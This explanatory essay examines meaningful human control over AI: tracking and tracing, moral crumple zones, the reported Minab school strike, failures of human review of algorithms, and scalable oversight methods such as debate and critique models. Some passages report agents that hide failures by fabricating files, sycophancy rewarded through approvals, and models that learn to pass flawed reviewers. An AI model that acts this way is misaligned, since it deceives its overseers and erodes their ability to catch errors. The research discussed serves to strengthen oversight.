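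The relevant reasons can come from someone other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, even if its owner disagrees with them. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is culpable.

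### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The person responsible for a harm need not be present when it occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink and drive. Similarly, whoever decided to deploy a machine may be responsible for what it does.

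Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which tracing fails although nobody intends misuse. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. No one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. Tracing is partly meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome.

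### Why approval is not enough

A person who presses a button whenever a light goes on adds nothing to tracking, because the result is the same whether the machine is right or wrong. Pressing the button also doesn't teach them how the machine works, so it cannot satisfy tracing. An investigator can identify who gave the approval, but that person may have had no fair chance of preventing the harm.

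A system can also be under meaningful control without anyone approving each action. If a self-driving car can't interact safely with cyclists, a city could keep it in a separate lane. The people who designed the lane would then contribute more to control than a passenger with a stop button.

Tracking fails in the benefits officer's case. The relevant reason for stopping payments is that the claimant has income the scheme counts, but the software flags back pay and concealed wages alike. The officer can restore tracking for a claimant by opening the file and applying the rule, but not by confirming every flag.

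Tracing is easier to satisfy here. A manager at the agency can understand what the software does and learn that it does not distinguish back pay from wages. The agency still needs to make sure that somebody does learn this and accepts responsibility for it. Otherwise the software's supplier may assume that officers catch such errors, while the officers assume that the software already applies the scheme's rules.

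The engineer's case fails both conditions. The engineer would approve the change even if it lost customers' updates, because none of the tests checks for that. Adding a test in which two processes write to the same account would fix this particular tracking failure, but someone would have to think of it first.

Tracing is harder to repair. The engineer knows that customers could rightly complain about lost data but doesn't understand how the new code handles simultaneous updates. A colleague who had written the code could explain it to the engineer and answer for it. But an AI agent wrote it, and perhaps nobody at the company understands it. The company could trace responsibility back to the manager who let the agent rewrite the account system, much as we trace a crash to the decision to drive drunk. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't give the company anyone who could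 have found the bug.

The condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the code, not that they already understand it. An engineer who could understand it after a month of study might meet the condition, even if the company never grants the time. But if agents start to write code that no expert can follow with any amount of study, even this weaker condition will not be met.

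### The moral crumple zone

When an organisation has someone approve decisions they don't control, that person is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

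One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light in the control room went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but they were working with instruments that misled them about the state of the reactor.

Modern oversight can deliberately put people in the same position. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. They argue that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to act on it. The benefits officer has the power but perhaps only ten minutes to understand the case. If a newspaper reports the claimant's case, the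 agency can still truthfully say that an officer reviewed the flag.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives a toll of at least 175 people, most of them children. Later reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

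The public evidence about the weapon and the site is good. Just Security reports that munitions experts found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate among the countries in the conflict. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

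The US military also acknowledges that it used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, in the campaign. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the attack.

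Maven's role in this strike is disputed, and the accounts rest mostly on unnamed officials. Several outlets reported that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the error to an outdated target code from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators also found that the military's systems did not share data and that it had missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than the software.

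In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had taken a less favourable view of Maven, listing excessive use of the system as a contributing factor alongside wrong intelligence and old images, according to a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because an outdated record could have put the school on the target list and too much trust in Maven could have kept anyone from checking it.

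Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

No official finding has settled any of this. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, and in July a group of Democratic senators demanded its results within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, relaying Bloomberg). The Pentagon had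 still not released it by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### Approving targets at speed

Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, insisted that humans approved the strike. That may well be true, but their approval doesn't establish that they had meaningful control.

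O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long each approval took. If 20 teams had divided the work equally, each would have had almost 29 minutes per target, and planners may have approved many targets before the war began. The public evidence doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

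More time alone might not have helped. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless someone compared current satellite photos with older ones. Relying on the old record, they would have approved the target whether it was a school or a naval building, so the process failed to track the most important fact about it.

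But an extra hour could have allowed somebody to request the comparison. According to Semafor, Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Commanders could use the time they save to check each target or to strike more of them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of the think tank RUSI said commanders were under greater pressure to create targets quickly. Under that pressure, a person may still approve every strike but be less and less able to prevent mistaken ones.

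Tracing also depends on records that the military may not keep. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, asked about a man killed in the US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without knowing whether software helped choose a target, no one can work out who should have understood the software's limits.

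Blaming Maven for the Minab strike could protect the institution just as well as making a moral crumple zone of whoever approved it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. If outdated records caused the error at Minab, the people who could have prevented it include those responsible for updating the records, who may never have seen the approval screen.

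### Turning the conditions into requirements

A sceptic could still object that the two conditions are too vague to use. An engineer can't build a system that responds to "the relevant reasons" without knowing whose reasons those are and how responsive the system must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition may disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about the norms it should follow. In their example of an unlawful commander, the weapon responds to the commander's reasons but not to those in the laws of war, and they count this as tracking. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to remove an ambiguity from the account and make it easier for designers to apply.

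Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues went further in 2023 by proposing four properties that developers can design for:

| Property | What it would require of the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| An explicit definition of the morally significant situations in which the system may operate | A list of the kinds of income the software can assess, with back pay sent to a person |
| Compatible representations of the task between the people and the AI | Software and officers that use the same definition of income |
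| Responsibility in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system | No blame for an officer who lacked the time or documents to check a flag |
| Explicit links between the AI's actions and people who know they are responsible | A named manager who answers for each type of flag |

Gaube and colleagues add that oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also divide the work of oversight among people who can stop single outputs, people who watch for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce legal obligations. This division would suit the Minab case, where the person approving a strike was badly placed to discover that a database was years out of date.

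To test the tracking condition, the agency could take 200 old claims and prepare two versions of each, identical except that the undeclared sum is back pay in one and current wages in the other. Both versions would then go through the software and the officers. If the officers stopped payments equally often in both, the process would not be tracking the scheme's rule. To test tracing, the agency could ask the responsible manager to predict which claims the software will get wrong, then check the predictions.

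The engineer's company could run similar tests. For instance, it could ask the person responsible for the new code what happens when two processes update the same account, then run the code to check the answer. But whoever designs such a test has to know which fact to vary. The agency can take its list of facts from the scheme's rules, whereas the company would first need someone who suspected that simultaneous updates might be a problem.

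## The case against relying on a human reviewer

If the benefits agency tested its officers on paired claims, it might find that they stop payments as often for back pay as for current wages. Most laws on automated decisions would still treat those officers as a safeguard. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments have no good reason to assume this safeguard works. Green reads the evidence as showing that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway also makes a flawed system look safe and leaves the reviewer to take the blame for its mistakes.

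### What the policies ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen stress that a person keeps the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

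A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade by adding a token reviewer. It also doesn't cover many of the most disputed systems, such as those used in courts and child-welfare agencies, because a person already makes the final decision there.

Discretion helps only if people overrule the algorithm in the right cases. In the experiments Green cites, algorithmic advice often made people's predictions more accurate, but they were typically wrong about when to depart from it. Police in London using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

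Guidance on "meaningful" involvement usually calls for reviewers who can override the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already override the system, and that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Even when people don't simply defer to the system, its output may change how they decide. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk assessment led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

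Bainbridge's irony applies here too, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than the staff who then have to check them. This argument is strongest when the reviewer and the algorithm have the same information. A person who predicts worse on average can still correct a particular case if they have information the software lacks, as the benefits officer would after reading the payslip.

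### False security and misplaced blame

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing defendants. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors and about due process, so it told judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because there is no point in using a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries still apply if it is allowed to. This criticism is a little strong, since a score can carry some weight without settling a case. But the court's remedy was a written list of concerns about the tool, which sets no limit on how much weight a judge may give the score.

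Agencies can also praise a system while playing down their reliance on it. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limits, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review.

When an automated system makes a mistake, the blame can fall on the people expected to catch it, as it did after a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed rather than the facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds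 the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system at all. Green extends Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone by arguing that a law can create one when it requires a human operator.

Part of Green's case would hold even if reviewers were excellent. Critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which would get worse if the system became more accurate. Good human review would make the system harder to oppose. This argument depends on a moral view of the technology, so experiments on reviewers can't settle it.

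### Judges and risk scores

American judges often make the opposite mistake to the London police. Many see a score estimating the risk that a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. According to the studies Green reviews, judges in several jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

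Reformers had expected these tools to cut incarceration sharply. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews studies that found a much smaller effect or none, largely because judges differed so much in how far they followed the tools. Albright found that the racial gap in detention in Kentucky grew after judges began to receive scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges in general overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

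Any particular override may still have been correct. A judge may know of a threat that the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. But facts outside the score could explain the racial pattern only if they differed systematically between Black and white defendants with equal scores.

Maryland offers a cleaner test because people had made errors calculating the recommended sentences there. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly low for violent offences.

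### Biased advice and biased reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether reviewers stop an algorithm from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much to repay of a loan that had tripled in value. They used the results to train models to predict who would work or repay well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" models used neither attribute.

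The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

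The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic one. Those who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. So neither the warning nor the human decision stopped the model's bias from affecting who was chosen.

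Yet these people often rejected the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, meaning that they tended to reject an algorithm's advice even when it was better than their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore ignore much of what a system recommends and still pass on its bias, since a slight push in the same direction over many decisions is enough to change the totals.

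The paper also concludes that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of people they already preferred, but its figures suggest a milder reading. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair model, the generic model and no model at all, so the advice neither increased nor reduced the effect of prejudice.

The experiment may exaggerate how badly reviewers guard against discrimination, because it paid them for picking good performers, not for being fair, and the generic models were more accurate. But many employers and banks have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

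Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a prejudice. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a more direct test of it by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. When the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human predictions. The same pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks, so the effect may depend on how alert people are to discrimination.

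Selective adherence is a problem for rules that measure oversight by how often reviewers disagree with the algorithm. Under some of the guidance Green reviewed, a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. An officer who dismisses a third of fraud flags would pass that test, even if nearly all the dismissed flags concerned claimants with familiar surnames.

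### The screeners of Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues found much better results at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, investigation became "mandatory", though a screener could drop the case with a supervisor's approval.

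A technical fault made the live system miscalculate some inputs, often as zero, so screeners saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Planting such errors on purpose in a service that protects children would have been unethical.

The screeners used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. After it was introduced, the share of calls they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% among those it marked, or would have marked, as mandatory, while the overall share stayed at around 45%. Among calls displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others,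 which suggests that the screeners had noticed real signs of need.

Screeners were worse at catching false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the cases displayed as mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Below the highest band of scores, they showed no strong tendency to discount a score that was too high. In Skitka's terms, they avoided errors of omission better than errors of commission. One likely reason is that missing an abused child seems much worse than making an unnecessary visit, though an unwarranted investigation also harms a family.

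De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study, including that it is retrospective and that many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. Its main benchmark, the corrected score, is also itself only a prediction. The screeners corrected individual cases but apparently didn't discover the fault causing the errors. The researchers think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded screeners to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

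### What the screeners had

The screeners had information that did not depend on the score. They heard the call and could open the county's records, where the figures the tool had miscalculated were still correct. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the characteristics the models had used and, for the fair models, gender and nationality, which they were not supposed to use.

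Students in an experiment at ETH Zurich were in a similar position. Sele and Chugunova describe it in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. The 292 students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles and a recommendation from either a statistical model or other people. Students were more willing to choose the algorithm when they could adjust the recommendation, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error. They had little besides the profiles to check the recommendations against, so they could not tell which ones were badly wrong.

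Authority and experience probably helped in Allegheny too. Screeners could override most scores on their own judgement, and they had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The researchers can't say which factor mattered most, because the screeners they studied had all of them.

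These advantages are not sufficient. Judges have more authority than call screeners, long experience and a case file, yet their overrides still widened racial gaps. The kind of error may explain part of the difference between judges and screeners. In Allegheny, a miscalculation made the score wrong, and the correct data were available to anyone who looked. A bail decision depends on a forecast that no file can confirm, which leaves more room for a judge's own assumptions. The benefits officer is in a similar position to the screeners if the payslip is in the file, but to the students if the officer has only a score and a line of explanation.

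Recruitment provides some further evidence in favour of people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) used a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters who searched a CV database by hand, an AI system that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's alone, and more human deliberation made the results fairer. The Joint Research Centre's generic models had the opposite effect on its participants. But a fairer list doesn't necessarily mean that recruiters spotted the AI's mistakes, because those who searched by hand never saw its suggestions.

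### Proof before use

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before an algorithm or any human oversight of it affects a real decision, the institution must show that it should use the algorithm and that the oversight works. Green does not want governments to remove the reviewer and let algorithms run alone.

The agency first justifies in writing its case for using the algorithm. Some uses would be off limits no matter how accurate the algorithm is, and Green suggests facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

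| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

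Before people and the algorithm share the work, the agency has to test them together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job. The agency could go ahead only if the combination improved decisions and the reviewers could do what the policy required. Afterwards it would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before deployment.

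The public or an elected body then has to approve the justification. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. They must first publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting.

The evidence from Allegheny suggests that such tests would be easy to get wrong. Laypeople working from short summaries would have had neither the county's records nor the screeners' experience, and could have failed a test that the real staff would have passed. Staff who know they are being watched might also do better than they would in routine work. An agency that wants the software would be running the trial, which is a conflict of interest. A council can also approve an unfair system that voters like, and Green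 admits that good public participation in such decisions is still an open challenge.

Institutional approval also can't replace an appeal, because a system that passes every test will still be wrong about some claimants. Green criticises the right to human intervention after a decision because it puts the burden on people already harmed, which is a good reason to prevent errors earlier as well.

### How the argument reached regulators

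The Joint Research Centre drew a conclusion close to Green's from its experiment. Its summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), called for moving from individual oversight to an integrated system of technical, organisational and policy measures. That September, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cited both Green and the experiment in a paper.

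EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Seven concern how people and machines interact, including the beliefs that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings. The last three are that operators know what to do, can do it, and have suitable intentions.

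In several of its examples, reviewers lacked what the Allegheny screeners had. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, staff were supposed to check debt notices before they went out. Many didn't, because their targets rewarded the number of notices, not their accuracy.

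Other examples concern reviewers' knowledge more than their working conditions, and suggest that expertise alone does not protect them from being misled. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In an experiment with 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong suggestions from an AI lowered accuracy at every level of experience.

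The EDPS is less pessimistic than Green. It treats oversight as one safeguard among several and thinks it can work if operators have the means to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system and the right intentions. It comes close to Green's reversal of the burden of proof when it says that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is in effect deciding by itself. This presumption isn't binding, because the paper offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often oversight fails.

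### Reviewers of AI agents

Green's reviewers mostly had to judge one score at a time. An engineer who supervises an AI agent has to follow its plans, tool use and file changes, which often come faster than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this kind of work both exposes people's limits and makes them worse at the job over time.

The first stage is approval fatigue. An agent keeps asking for permission, most requests are harmless, and the person stops reading them closely. In the second stage, the person's skills fade, as Bainbridge observed of operators who only monitor. People who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire those skills. Reviewers would then lack the experience the Allegheny screeners had of working without a score.

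The last stage affects the AI itself. Suppose a tired engineer approves a change because the agent's summary is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the next version will tend to produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers will then check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it if the developer keeps rewarding approval when approved work isn't always correct.

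The evidence for these stages is uneven. Researchers have measured automation bias repeatedly, though mostly with older systems. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of fatigue relies heavily on users' own accounts of how tedious it is to supervise coding agents. They also cite a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of how experienced developers oversee agents. Some of the developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but a study of current habits can't show that the developers used to be more careful.

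The evidence for skill loss comes mainly from work other than supervising AI agents. It includes an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies after getting used to AI assistance, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It is reasonable to infer that engineers would lose skills in a similar way, but it is unknown how quickly this would happen or whether occasional practice would prevent it.

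The training loop is the most speculative part, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". There is evidence for some of its components. Cheng and colleagues found that language models endorse what users say more often than other people do, and that users prefer the models that do this, so approval can reward the wrong behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that agents sometimes hide a failure, for instance by fabricating a file they couldn't obtain. But Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether training an agent on careless approvals makes it harder to oversee. The claim that agents will learn which faults their overseers tend to miss is also an inference.

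Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. Screeners in Allegheny adapted to a new tool without deferring to it, but that tool produced one number per case, and the screeners already knew the work. Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision, but if developers align them by training on people's approvals, the alignment depends on the reviewers whose judgement is in doubt.

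Companies could measure much of this directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The rejection rate alone isn't enough, because it could fall either because the reviewer is getting tired or because the agent is getting better. An engineer who caught eight out of ten planted errors in January and three in June would be losing the ability or the will to check, however much the agent had improved. To test the training loop as well, the developer would have to train one version of the agent on all approvals and another only on approvals from reviewers who had caught the planted errors, then see which version's mistakes were harder for fresh reviewers to find.

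## The case for using AI to help people supervise more capable AI

An engineer who catches eight planted errors in January and three in June may need a lighter workload, or more practice at writing code unaided. But suppose the engineer missed one kind of error in both months because recognising it takes knowledge of simultaneous updates the engineer never had. More time or more power to reject changes won't fix that. Research on scalable oversight deals with such cases. Its main proposal is to divide the review so that AI systems search for errors and the person makes only judgements they can make reliably.

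Green proposes that institutions test their reviewers first and, if the reviewers fail, often leave the decision to people alone. A benefits agency can do that because its officers assessed claims before the software existed. This approach is less useful when a company's AI system does work that nobody there could do. The company could refuse to use such a system, but anyone who trains one still has to decide which outputs to reward. If developers reward code that looks correct to an engineer who can't tell whether it is, the next model will be better at writing code that looks correct, whether or not it is.

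The proposal is plausible because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, the engineer might never find the lost account update unaided, but if an AI reviewer identifies the two functions involved and the order of events that triggers the bug, the engineer can reproduce that sequence and see an update disappear. Showing that the code contains no such bug is harder, since no single run would prove it.

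### Building up from easier judgements

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person starts with a model that can answer only simple questions. The person answers a harder question by splitting it into simple ones, giving those to copies of the model and combining the replies. The developer then trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly. The person can use copies of the new model to answer even harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

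The engineer might ask whether the change can lose a customer's data. That question splits into which functions write to an account, whether any two of them can run at once, and what happens if they do. If a person can combine ten answers at a time, three cycles would be enough for a question with 1,000 parts, and the person would never read more than ten answers at once. But errors accumulate. If each of ten answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of them is, and the next model learns from the result. Some tasks also may not split into parts that make sense separately.

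Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, builds up from simple evaluations to harder ones, rather than building up answers. A reward model predicts which outputs people would prefer, so a developer can use its scores to train another system without asking a person each time. For example, people might first judge summaries of single functions. The developer trains a reward model on those judgements and uses it to train an assistant that summarises code well. People then judge whole code changes with the help of the assistant's summaries, and the developer uses those judgements to train the next reward model. Nobody has to be able to write the change, even in pieces, but a misleading summary in an early round can distort every later round.

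A more direct aid is an AI-written critique. One model writes the code, a second model (perhaps a copy of the first) lists faults and their locations, and the engineer checks each one. The developer can reward the second model when the engineer confirms a fault. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not do better than CriticGPT did on its own. A critique can show that a fault exists, but if the critic lists none, the engineer doesn't know whether the code is sound or the critic missed something.

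In weak-to-strong generalisation, the developer trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, hoping it will learn what the supervisor was aiming at without learning the mistakes. This method gives the reviewer no help. Burns and colleagues tested it with small models standing in for human supervisors. The strong models generally did better than their supervisors but worse than strong models trained on correct labels.

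Whether a capable model can learn the right pattern from flawed human labels depends on the kind of mistakes they contain. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 code changes as safe or unsafe and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, the simplest pattern that fits most of the labels may be the true difference between safe and unsafe code. But if the engineer always approves code that loses simultaneous updates, that mistake is also a consistent pattern, and the model can learn to write code that this engineer approves even when it is unsafe.

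### Debate and PSPACE

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and reply to each other. A less capable judge picks the winner, which the developer then rewards. If one debater doesn't mention a fault in its own case, the other can win by pointing it out, so debate is also one way to address the problem of a critic that lists no faults.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, which includes finding the factors of a number, by checking a solution from a single adviser. They showed that the same judge can decide any problem in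 PSPACE with two debaters who play optimally.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe it is much larger than NP. One PSPACE problem is whether the first player in a board game can force a win within 40 moves. With ten legal moves at every turn, there are up to 10⁴⁰ possible games, and no judge could read them all.

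A debate reduces this to one game. One debater claims that the first player can force a win and plays that side, while the other denies it and plays the opposing side. If both play perfectly, the first debater wins only when the claim is true. The judge only has to follow 40 moves and see who won.

The theorem assumes perfect play, which could require far more computation than any real model has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later developed "doubly-efficient" debate, in which both debaters work in polynomial time and the judge does less work than they do. Both results assume idealised judges, so they don't establish whether a tired engineer can do the judge's part.

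### Finding one wrong step in 1,000

Suppose an AI system produces a 1,000-step argument that the rewritten account code never loses an update. A second system reports that this claim is false. The engineer can't read the whole argument and wouldn't understand all of it.

The defender has to state what it has established by step 500, for instance that every function that changes a balance uses the same lock, which makes one process wait until another has finished. The opponent must then say which half contains the mistake, rejecting the statement if the mistake is in steps 1 to 500 and accepting it if the mistake is in steps 501 to 1,000. The debaters then divide that half in the same way.

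After *k* rounds, about 1,000/2ᵏ steps remain. Ten rounds are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the mistake is at step 738, the dispute narrows like this:

| Round | Steps in dispute | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 501–1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 501–750 | 250 |
| 3 | 626–750 | 125 |
| 4 | 689–750 | 62 |
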